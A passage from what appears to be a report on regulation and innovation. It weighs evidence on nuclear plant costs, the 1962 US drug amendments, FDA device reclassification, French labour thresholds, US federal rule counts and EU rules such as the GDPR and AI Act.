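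Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that earlier studies covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, almost all of them French or American. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Cost trends varied widely, and costs fell in South Korea, so they concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Nordhaus went further in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favours nuclear power. He argued that only the United States had seen dramatic cost increases.

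Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, answered that the newer study's own data showed costs rising almost everywhere from the 1970s. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. They also thought the French figures were far too low. The auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and adding these and EDF's full interest charges raised the cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion.

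Their main objection was that Lovering and her colleagues used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, as if the plant were built in a night. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion overnight, its owner spends the money evenly over the construction period, and interest is 8% a year. The total is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $9.4 billion if it takes fifteen. The overnight figure is $5 billion in both cases, so it leaves out most of the cost of delay, and that cost is one of the main ways oversight could slow the technology down.

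Overnight costs are useful because they exclude interest. Interest rates were very high in the United States around 1980, so a comparison that included them would partly measure American monetary policy. In a later response, *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) accused their critics of confusing the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final bills. A plant can go far over budget without costing more than the one before it. The best comparison would report overnight cost, construction time and interest separately, but the poor data from several countries would still be a problem.

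The two sides disagree less about oversight than their tone suggests. Both accept that costs rose much faster in America than in France, and that regulation after the Three Mile Island accident was one of the reasons.

### How much came from safety rules

Higher costs under stricter rules don't prove that the rules caused the increase. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues tried to trace the causes in detail. They found that, across 107 American plants, costs more than doubled each time total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

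One study divided the cost of a nuclear plant of a particular Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost. According to the government database the study used, these costs came from a mixture of new safety rules, owners' reactions to the rules, rebuilding after design changes, and low morale among workers. The 72% therefore can't be attributed to regulation alone or to bad management alone.

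The researchers could analyze the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, in more detail. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to research and redesign, and about 30% to safety staff and inspections slowing work on site. Most of the remaining 40% or so came from falling productivity with no direct link to safety rules. In a survey of workers at six plants, for example, missing tools and materials accounted for 27% of unproductive time.

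The 30% for safety applies only to the increase in the containment building's cost, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to a whole plant. The building's direct costs were 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. The figure also depends on judgement, because the researchers had to divide each fall in productivity among several causes. Some of the redesign was for safety too. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, which requires a separate and much thicker steel shell. Safety therefore probably accounts for more than 30% of the increase in the building's cost, though it is unclear how much of the redesign was required by rules.

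### Two accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and then ordered many changes to plants. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to Nordhaus, and the costs of those plants soared. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979.

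The American industry was in trouble before the accident, though. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the country's cancellations came before it. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 onwards, while demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected. The accident made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete, but even without it many utilities would have had little reason to order more reactors.

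The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. It killed about 30 people within months and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet state controlled its nuclear industry centrally, but the ministries that built and ran the reactors had little independent supervision. Tests in 1983 had revealed a dangerous flaw in the control rods, but the designers had not fixed it or properly warned the operators.

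Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. France kept building new ones. In the break-even formula, the halt, *L*, was permanent in Italy and close to zero in France. An accident in one country can therefore stop work in another that had no say in the first country's safety rules, a drawback that Mokyr's argument about rival states leaves out. The worldwide slowdown also had other causes, since annual construction starts on new reactors had peaked in the mid-1970s, a decade before Chernobyl.

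### American licensing since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up its decisions. Commercial applicants, as well as builders of test reactors, now get quicker reviews. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November it approved a four-reactor plant for the chemical company Dow in Texas, on an 18-month schedule.

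The agency has also shortened the hearings at which opponents can contest a licence. These often took years, partly because they started only after the staff had finished a technical review. Under a rule the NRC finished in October 2026, hearings will start during the review and should take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule saves time by running two steps at once, as vaccine companies did in 2020, and doesn't change the safety standards applicants must meet.

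A rule announced in November is more likely to affect safety. It limits reviews by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert committee that in 1956 warned against building Fermi 1, mainly to new technologies and important safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports the change. Patteson's *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress had objected to a bill with a similar aim that summer. The loss may be small if the committee drops only routine reviews, but somebody has to decide in advance which reviews are routine.

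It is hard to say how much of the new speed is due to the 2025 order. The head of X-energy, which designed the Texas reactors, partly credited reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). The Clinch River site had already passed an early review in 2019. Both plants still need a separate licence before they can operate.

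Faster permits may not lead to many more reactors. Dow hasn't decided whether to build its plant, and told World Nuclear News that it would consider whether the project was competitive and whether it could afford the capital. In an earlier project, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 to build two more reactors, got permission in 2012 and put the second into service in 2024. An 18-month review would have saved them a little over two years out of sixteen. Most of the delay came during construction, although safety inspections and design approvals continued then too.

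### Differences that come together

France and the United States differed in every row of the table above, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. France's stable rules may have kept costs down, but so may its single buyer, which could order many copies of one design and had good reason to learn from its mistakes. The causes also affect each other. Regulators find it harder to write stable rules when dozens of utilities are building different plants, and a government that fears running out of fuel is more likely to override local opposition.

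The pattern is less clear when more countries are included. Britain had a state-owned monopoly like France's, but its Dungeness B plant took from 1965 to 1983 to produce any power. Japan had several private regional utilities, and since 1990 it has built reactors faster than most countries, as have China and South Korea. France itself became slower. EDF began building a new reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and planned to finish it in five years, but connected it to the grid only in December 2024. France still had a dominant, government-backed utility, but before Flamanville it had not started a reactor for more than fifteen years, and its safety rules and suppliers had changed.

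Comparing plants within one country removes some of these differences. Florida Power & Light built the second reactor at St. Lucie in about six years, from 1977 to 1983, despite the new rules that followed Three Mile Island. The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire started a year earlier but didn't get a full operating licence until 1990. Both projects had the same federal regulator, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. Seabrook also had more determined opponents, including the government of neighbouring Massachusetts, and its main owner went bankrupt. Good management and friendlier local politics saved time in Florida, but every American utility had to follow the NRC's rules, so the comparison can't show how much faster St. Lucie would have been built without them.

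## Statistical studies of drug and device approval

Approval rules for medicines and medical devices have sometimes changed for one group of products, or in one country, while similar products stayed under the old rules. This lets researchers make closer comparisons than they can with nuclear plants. The most studied change followed the thalidomide disaster.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

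Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. More than 10,000 women who took it, mainly in Europe and Australia, had babies with severe deformities, such as hands attached directly to the shoulders. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the company Merrell for more data and still had not approved the drug when German and Australian doctors discovered the danger in 1961.

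Since 1938, American companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe, but approval was automatic if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which ended automatic approval and required proof that a drug worked. Companies also had to submit animal results and a testing plan before trying a drug on people.

Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) makes this point and argues that Congress used the tragedy to pass an unrelated law. That is true of the law's main requirement, proof of effectiveness. But Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, with very little supervision, and some of the American victims' mothers got it that way. The law's new rules on human testing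 addressed that danger.

Kelsey's delay protected American children because people in other countries were already taking thalidomide. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned of the danger. Gans makes the same objection to regulators who hope to learn about a product by keeping it off the market.

### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs the amendments had prevented. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related their number to measures of demand for medicine, such as the number of prescriptions. He then forecast how many would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to the law.

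The average number of new drugs fell from 43 a year in the decade before the amendments to 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib. Hooper and Henderson report that the later figure was 61% below Peltzman's forecast. That implies a forecast of about 41 a year, so Peltzman in effect assumed that the 1950s boom would have continued.

The 1962 amendments to American drug law might not have caused the decline in new drugs. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 paper by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, lists several other possible causes. Scientists might have already made the easiest discoveries, thalidomide might have frightened companies and doctors, and better tests for side effects might have raised costs regardless of the law. Research productivity also seems to have started falling before the amendments. The paper estimates that the number of new drugs per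 dollar of American research fell by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960, though this figure is imprecise.

The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, objected in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years, which would mean that the law had stopped only minor ones. Grabowski and colleagues replied that most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline too. Sales data also count against Schmidt's claim. If the law had stopped mainly minor drugs, the average new drug's share of the market should have grown as the number of new drugs fell from 233 in 1957–61 to 76 in 1967–71. It did not grow, because average sales per new drug rose by 83% while the whole market roughly doubled.

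Peltzman checked whether the missing drugs were useless by consulting the ratings of hospitals, state health programmes and the American Medical Association. He concluded that fewer than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective, both before and after 1962. In a later and much harsher review, the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 older products ineffective by 1984. Many of these were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman didn't count, so both figures may be right. They still suggest that the law did more good than a count of new chemical entities can show.

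### The British comparison

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison. Thalidomide had been sold there, and British companies could draw on the same science, but Britain didn't require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The researchers counted the new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research, in 1963 prices.

| Period | United States | Britain |
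|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, productivity had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and a third in Britain. After adjusting for the British trend, the researchers estimated that the amendments had roughly doubled the average cost of a new American drug, accounting for more than a third of the total rise in cost. British productivity fell faster than American productivity in the early 1970s, just as Britain's stricter law took effect.

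The American law probably contributed to the British decline, since British companies also wanted to sell in the United States. That would make the estimate too low. The comparison also relies on only two years of British data from before 1962, so an unusually good year for discoveries in either country could have distorted it. The study supports Peltzman's view that the law slowed drug development, but suggests that he blamed it for too much of the American decline.

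Lighter review of one kind of product can also slow the development of another. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) examined the easing of rules for generic drugs after 2017. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. He estimated that easier entry for generics discourages the development of new drugs, but that consumers gained more from competition than they lost. He also found very large benefits from the faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, but Operation Warp Speed funded vaccine development too, so this case is a poor test of the effect of review alone.

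### Reclassified medical devices

The FDA has regulated medical devices in three risk classes since 1976. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, usually only have to register their factories. Makers of Class II devices normally have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In a survey, 204 mostly young companies reported that this cost an average of $24 million and took ten months, though they had an incentive to overstate the burden. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, which the companies said cost an average of $75 million.

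As evidence builds up, the FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies 12 types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear contact lenses, digital mammography machines, spinal fusion implants and machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. The main analysis excludes changes that companies requested, because a company might make its request just when it has a new product ready. The paper also studies a larger group of simpler products, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

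The timing was often hard to predict. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change for contact lenses, partly because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential files. This delay helps the study because officials do not seem to have been reacting to a sudden advance in the technology.

Rogers used three comparison groups for the difference-in-differences estimates. The first consisted of devices that the FDA reclassified only after his study period. The second consisted of devices with similar medical uses and risks. For example, he compared daily-wear contact lenses with extended-wear lenses. For the third, his preferred group, he matched each reclassified device type with two never-reclassified types that had similar figures in the previous five years. In all three comparisons, he found no sign that the groups were diverging before the change.

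The table gives his estimates with matched devices. The figures are yearly averages for each device type.

| Outcome | III to II: before | III to II: estimated effect | II to I: before | II to I: estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | 8.25 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (could be chance) |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No comparable data | No comparable data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
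| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (weak evidence) | 0.21 | −0.4 (weak evidence) |

Moving from strict to moderate review raised patent filings by about 140% and device submissions by about 315%. The other comparison groups showed even larger increases in patents, and the new patents also attracted more citations. Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose over several years. Companies apparently began by submitting products they had already developed or sold in Europe, then invested in new ones. Lighter review seems to have sped up both the use and the development of devices.

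Companies with the least experience with the FDA increased their submissions by roughly 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This fits Thomas's finding that drug regulation hurts small firms most.

Moving from moderate to minimal review had a smaller effect. Patents rose by about 60%, but Rogers couldn't rule out chance when he used matched devices. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and he reports that the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32% on a logarithmic scale, or about 27% in ordinary terms. Rogers used an AI model to link devices to procedures, and when he used medical coders' links instead, the fall was about 13%. He attributes the lower prices to competition between more suppliers. It seems unlikely that buyers paid less because they trusted the devices less, at least for hospital beds and routine blood tests.

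### How large and how general the effects are

The starting numbers in Rogers's study were small, at about eight patents a year for each device type that moved from Class III to Class II, so modest changes produce large percentages. For example, the reported 600% increase in companies submitting their first device is a rise from about one company every 14 years to one every two years. With only 12 device types, the estimates are also uncertain. The increase of 11.6 patents a year is compatible with a true effect of anything from about 2 to 21.

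Rogers's method of finding patents is another source of doubt. His search for words from the FDA's device descriptions also found patents on some drugs and other related technologies. Restricting the search to patents that an AI model identified as devices reduced the estimated increase from 11.6 to 7.8. The starting number fell too, so the percentage increase was about the same.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, raised a more serious objection to an earlier version of the study. He pointed out that the reclassified devices were very different from other Class III devices. The FDA chose them because it thought lighter rules would be enough to keep them safe. Rogers accepts that his results apply only to lower-risk devices within each class. A company making a new heart valve might respond to lighter review as strongly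 as a contact lens company did, but the risks to patients would be quite different. Fiedler also asked why, if the deregulated devices were so similar to the matched ones, the FDA had treated them differently.

### What happened to accidents

Rogers concludes that serious accidents did not rise significantly after the move from Class III to Class II. This is true of all serious events combined, but in the comparison with matched devices, hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type, an increase he calls "economically meaningful". With another statistical method, the increase in hospitalisations was significant in all three comparisons. In slides for an earlier version of the study, Rogers wrote that this kind of change "May Decrease Product Safety".

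More people probably used the devices after the change, so each use may have been no more dangerous than before. Rogers couldn't check, because he could link too few of these devices to insurance claims. His cost-benefit estimate allows for about one extra death a year for each reclassified type. Valuing a life at $10 million, he puts the yearly harm at about $11 million and the benefit from new patents at $32 million. The estimate leaves out whatever patients lose if companies do fewer tests of how well their devices work.

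After devices moved from Class II to Class I, by contrast, reported hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than Rogers would have expected. Removing a safety review seems unlikely to have produced so large an improvement.

Fiedler suggested that part of the answer might be a change in the FDA's accident database, which began including reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, the year of the first large deregulation. The deregulated devices had averaged only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, so their reports could not have fallen by the estimated 1.8. To produce that estimate, reports in the comparison group must have risen by at least 1.6 a year. The main finding is therefore that reports grew much less for deregulated devices than for the comparison group. The two groups did not differ before 1996, but the database was nearly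 empty then, so this is weak evidence that they would have stayed alike without deregulation.

Rogers has since answered some of this criticism. He found that serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, as did accidents per procedure among the devices he could link to insurance claims. Recalls of deregulated devices declined too, starting about seven years after the change. Recalls don't depend on the accident database, so their decline is good evidence that the improvement was at least partly real.

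The public database also omitted some accidents, because from 1999 to 2019 the FDA let companies report them in summaries that it did not publish. Cunningham and Kao (2024), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, count 5.8 million such reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public database. The unpublished reports covered only 102 types of device, so they may not affect Rogers's results much, but a study that used the public figures for those types would miss many accidents.

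### Lawsuits and product age

Rogers attributes the improvement in safety mainly to the threat of lawsuits. In the early 1990s, a company whose Class II device injured someone could often defend itself in court by arguing that it had complied with FDA rules. It lost this defence when the device moved to Class I. A large company then had good reason to make its products safer, while a small one could limit what it paid by going bankrupt. Consistent with this explanation, safety improved most at large companies, which also filed more patents that mentioned safety. When the FDA deregulated more than 200 device types in 2015, both companies' exposure to lawsuits and the safety of their devices hardly changed.

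The dates only partly fit this explanation. In 1996 the Supreme Court greatly weakened the defence for Class II devices. Devices that stayed in Class II therefore lost much of their protection too, and those deregulated in 1998 had little protection left by then. Lawsuits may still have mattered, but the ruling makes it hard to attribute the difference between the two groups to them.

Lawsuits would probably be a weaker substitute for drug review than for device review. A 1977 article on the Cato Institute's website argues that without large controlled trials, doctors learn little about a drug from their own patients. A patient may get worse because the drug was wrong or because the disease progressed, whereas a broken spinal implant usually shows up on an X-ray.

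Rogers's other explanation is that older types of device are better understood. When a device is new, a review may reveal unforeseen ways it can fail. After decades of use, engineers know about most of these failures and can write standards to prevent them. He estimated that reclassification tended to raise the share of accidents that were serious among younger types and lower it among older ones. The dividing age was about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I.

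The 30-year estimate comes from only 25 device types, including some that companies had asked the FDA to reclassify. That is too little evidence to justify relaxing the rules for every device type over 30 years old, which would cover more than 80% of current Class III types. But the general pattern is plausible, and it supports Koh and Sanguanmoo's idea of a limit that rises as regulators learn.

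### Review and trust

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that review can make a market larger. His book *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes how the FDA's reputation came to shape the behaviour of companies and doctors. In an article the same year, he and two colleagues modelled how approval could make consumers confident enough to try new products.

Suppose a working drug is worth $100 to a patient and a useless one is worth nothing. If patients believe that 40% of new drugs work, they will pay up to $40. A working drug that costs $50 per patient to develop and make will then never reach the market. If review adds $10 to the cost but convinces patients that 90% of approved drugs work, they will pay up to $90 and the company can make a profit. Review would waste money if patients could already reliably tell which drugs worked.

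Hooper and Henderson think doctors and patients can manage without the FDA's judgement of effectiveness. They note that more than one in five outpatient prescriptions in the United States is for a use the agency hasn't approved. This shows that doctors will often act without proof of effectiveness, but the drugs they prescribe have still passed the FDA's safety review and been found effective for another use. It isn't evidence that patients would accept drugs nobody had reviewed.

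Figures from the 1960s don't show a clear gain in doctors' confidence in new drugs. If requiring proof of effectiveness from 1962 had made doctors much keener on new drugs, each one should have won a larger share of the market, especially with fewer rivals. But thalidomide had just made people more suspicious of new drugs, and that suspicion could have cancelled out such a gain.

For established devices, Rogers's results count against Carpenter's trust argument, because more companies entered the market after the FDA relaxed its rules. Hospitals had used these devices for years and could judge them from experience. The argument should apply better to products that buyers cannot judge for themselves, which Rogers didn't study.

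More information can also reduce innovation. In June 2019 the FDA published its hidden accident reports and closed the programme that had allowed them to stay hidden. Cunningham and Kao found that a company's chance of getting a new device approved in a given year then fell by 41% in the affected markets, compared with other markets. They think companies invested less because they could no longer hide bad news. The affected markets were much larger and riskier than the others, and Cunningham and Kao plan to find a better comparison group. If the result holds, companies had been innovating faster partly because buyers didn't know about accidents.

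Carpenter has also studied whether hurrying reviewers makes drugs less safe. Since 1992 the FDA has had deadlines for drug reviews, in return for fees from companies. In 2008 he and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter concluded that Congress should pay for more reviewers and attend to the quality of reviews as well as their speed. More staff could shorten the wait without lowering the standard of proof.

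### First products of a kind

The first company to develop a new type of device may face a longer review than its imitators. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) compared approval times for high-risk devices and found that the first product in a category spent about seven months (34%) longer under review than later ones. She estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

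Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Reviews became much faster once the FDA published clear guidelines on the evidence it wanted. The FDA could therefore review some new devices faster by explaining its requirements sooner, without weakening them. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be first in a new category, perhaps because they couldn't afford the wait.

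In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. European rules required less testing before sale than American ones, so European patients could choose from more stents and got them earlier, but they and their doctors knew less about which stents were good. Grennan and Town weighed earlier access against better information and concluded that American requirements were close to the best level for patients and companies overall, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. Fiedler thinks their evidence on how rules affect entry is broadly consistent with Rogers's, though the two studies point to different policies. Stents were high-risk devices that were still changing quickly, while the devices Rogers studied were safer and better understood.

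Even the stent study compared versions of a product that doctors already used. Rogers says his results concern improvements to existing technologies "rather than the emergence of radically new ones". His method needs a record of patents and accidents from before the rule change, and similar products under the old rules, and a radically new product has neither. Its early record may also depend heavily on one or two accidents, as in gene therapy after 1999, so an average from contact lenses or hospital beds is a poor guide to how oversight would affect it.

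## Statistical studies of business rules and research funding

The FDA reviews a medical device by examining the invention itself. Most rules that affect inventors are less direct, and cover how a company treats its staff or its customers' data, or which experiments a government will pay for. Economists have studied some of these rules one at a time, much as Rogers studied reclassified devices, and have also tried to measure the effect of thousands of rules at once.

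### The fiftieth employee

Once a French company reaches 50 employees, labour law requires it to fund a works council with at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. France has unusually many companies just below this threshold. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether companies that avoid growing past it also invent less.

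In French company records, the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, the size at which additional regulations take effect. A successful invention brings orders, and a firm with 48 employees would have to hire people to fill them, so inventing carries the extra cost of complying with those rules. But the drop might also reflect unambitious owners, who would keep their firms small and have no interest in inventing even without the rules. The researchers looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports grew for reasons outside their control. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. This is stronger evidence because it compares firms that all had the same kind of good luck.

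The drop just below 50 employees comes straight from the data, but estimating the loss for the whole economy requires a model. In Aghion and colleagues' model, firms grow by inventing new products, and the labour rules act like a tax on the profits of firms above the threshold. The 2021 working paper put the loss at about 5.4% of all innovation in the economy. The later journal version estimated a tax of about 2.6% and a loss of 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These totals are much less certain than the drop below the threshold, because most of the loss happens inside firms that have already crossed it, and France has no large firms exempt from the rules to compare them with.

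The rules seem to discourage only small improvements. If a modest improvement took a firm from 49 employees to 52, the extra profit might not cover the new costs, but the profit from a breakthrough that took it to 500 easily would. Aghion and colleagues identified radical inventions by how often later patents cited them and how novel their wording was, and found no decline in these. In 2014, by contrast, Griffith and Macartney compared subsidiaries of multinational companies in different countries and found that strict job protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones. They studied a different kind of labour rule, and countries with strict job protection differ in many other ways, so the French evidence is probably more reliable on this point.

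The study is only indirect evidence about oversight of technology. No official reviews the firm's research, and a furniture maker has the same duties as a gene-editing company. A works council can't make an invention safer or reassure its buyers, so the study measures the burden of complying with a rule but none of the benefits a safety review might bring. Its most useful lesson is that any oversight that begins at a fixed firm size gives firms a reason to stay just below that size.

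### Counting federal rules

American business has become less dynamic over several decades. New businesses fell from 13.7% of all businesses in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. Federal regulation grew over the same period, so it seemed a likely cause. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested this explanation with a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rulebook. A text-sorting program estimates which industries each passage applies to. By this measure, waste management has more than ten times as much regulation as courier services.

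A study of 75 industries from 1999 to 2013 found that business formation did not fall more in industries where the rules grew faster. It also found no significant harm to the rate of job creation, even after allowing two years for the rules to take effect or counting the rules on each industry's suppliers. Dynamism also declined in lightly regulated industries.

A result like this does not rule out a fairly large effect. By their figures, doubling an industry's rules could lower its startup rate by about one percentage point or raise it by nearly two. A one-point drop would be half the national decline between 1980 and the recession.

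*Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, also objects that Goldschlag and Tabarrok's measure counts a rule requiring a firm to hang a poster in the staff room the same as a rule requiring a power station to install equipment costing billions. Goldschlag and Tabarrok had checked for random errors in their measure by looking at longer periods and broader industries, where such errors should partly cancel out, and found no hidden harm. But their check would not reveal the harm if a few expensive rules caused most of it, because those rules would barely change the count.

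The study also measures business activity, which is only loosely related to technology, since a new restaurant counts as much as a new chip design company. The study is good evidence against blaming federal rules as a whole for the decline in startups, but it doesn't show much about whether a particular rule slowed a particular technology.

### European rules and patents

European rules on data, climate and AI are closer to oversight of technology. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. The European Green Deal, which the European Commission announced in December 2019, is a programme of climate laws and investment. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) compared applications to the European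 Patent Office in each field before and after 2018, 2019 and 2021.

EU patenting grew in all three fields, and faster than American patenting in two of them. In privacy and security technology the EU fell well behind, but this reversed when the researchers counted only what they call high-quality patents.

| Rule and field | EU growth, all patents | US growth, all patents | EU growth, "high-quality" patents | US growth, "high-quality" patents |
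|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy and security | 23% | 47% | 71% | 44% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 20% | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| AI Act proposal: core AI methods | 98% | 79% | 127% | 105% |

Tomić and Dragičević think the GDPR may have discouraged weak patents while companies kept working on valuable ones. But their filter for high-quality patents selects those whose applicants come from more than one country or whose inventors live in at least three. A patent by inventors in Brussels, Cologne and Lille would pass, while one by inventors in Boston, Austin and Seattle would not. If European companies began to cooperate more across borders, the number of "high-quality" patents would rise even if quality did not improve. Counting later citations, as Aghion and colleagues did, would be a better test.

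The AI figures cover only one year after the proposal. Tomić and Dragičević compare 2021 with the average of the previous five years, when AI patenting was growing quickly everywhere. Companies that applied for a patent in 2021 had probably done much of the research before the Commission published its proposal that April, and the proposal did not yet bind anyone. The figures therefore can't show how the AI Act affects innovation. At most, they show that the proposal did not stop European companies from patenting.

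### A test that could not find an effect

Tomić and Dragičević also used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the rules. They combined other countries in the proportions that best matched the EU's record before the rules, then treated the gap that opened afterwards as the rules' effect. For privacy patents, the best match was 70% United States and 30% Japan. After 2018 the EU fell 4.6 percentage points below this combination.

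To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers pretended in turn that each of 11 other countries had adopted the rule, and measured the gap each time. The EU's fall was the third largest of the 12. By this test, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about a quarter of the time (3 ÷ 12). Researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. With 12 entries, the lowest possible figure is 8.3% (1 ÷ 12), so the test could not have found a significant effect however much damage the law had done.

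The method was even less useful for the other two fields. No mix of countries resembled the EU in climate technology, where the EU was already far ahead, and there was again only one year of AI data after the proposal.

The study compares 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 and estimates that regulation explains just 1.7% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. The margin of error runs from −4% to 9.7%, so regulation might explain none of the gap or almost a tenth of it. More importantly, the study measures regulation with a general index of how far rules restrict competition in product markets, not an index of privacy, climate or AI law.

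The calculation also separates regulation from things that regulation may affect. It attributes 51% of the gap to fragmented capital markets and 48% to Europe's smaller share of high-tech industry. The factors overlap, so the shares add up to about 155%. But European capital markets are fragmented partly because each country has its own tax and insolvency laws, and strict rules could be one reason Europe has less high-tech industry. The 1.7% figure therefore probably understates the role of rules in general, and it doesn't measure the role of the three rules the study is about.

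Two of the three sets of rules came with subsidies. The Green Deal had an investment plan of €1 trillion, and the EU accompanied the AI Act with research grants and a €43 billion programme for computer chips. Because the rules and the spending rose together, with a correlation above 0.95, Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects, and they describe the results for climate and AI as the combined effect of both. This fits the idea that oversight that directs technology toward a field speeds up that field, but it does not show what effect the restraints had on their own.

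The GDPR had no matching subsidies, so they treat it as the cleanest test of regulation alone. It is also the only case in which total EU patenting fell behind American patenting. This is weak evidence of harm, because their own checks raised doubts about whether the two followed the same trend before 2018.

They also looked for signs that European inventors were working for American companies. In 2022, EU applicants filed the equivalent of about 98 AI patents by inventors living in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 by inventors living in the EU. This suggests that American companies are not relying heavily on laboratories in Europe. But the records give only an inventor's current country of residence, so they can't show whether Europe's inventors are leaving. A Danish researcher who had moved to California, for example, would count as American.

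### Apps after the privacy law

The GDPR looks far more harmful in a study of phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%.

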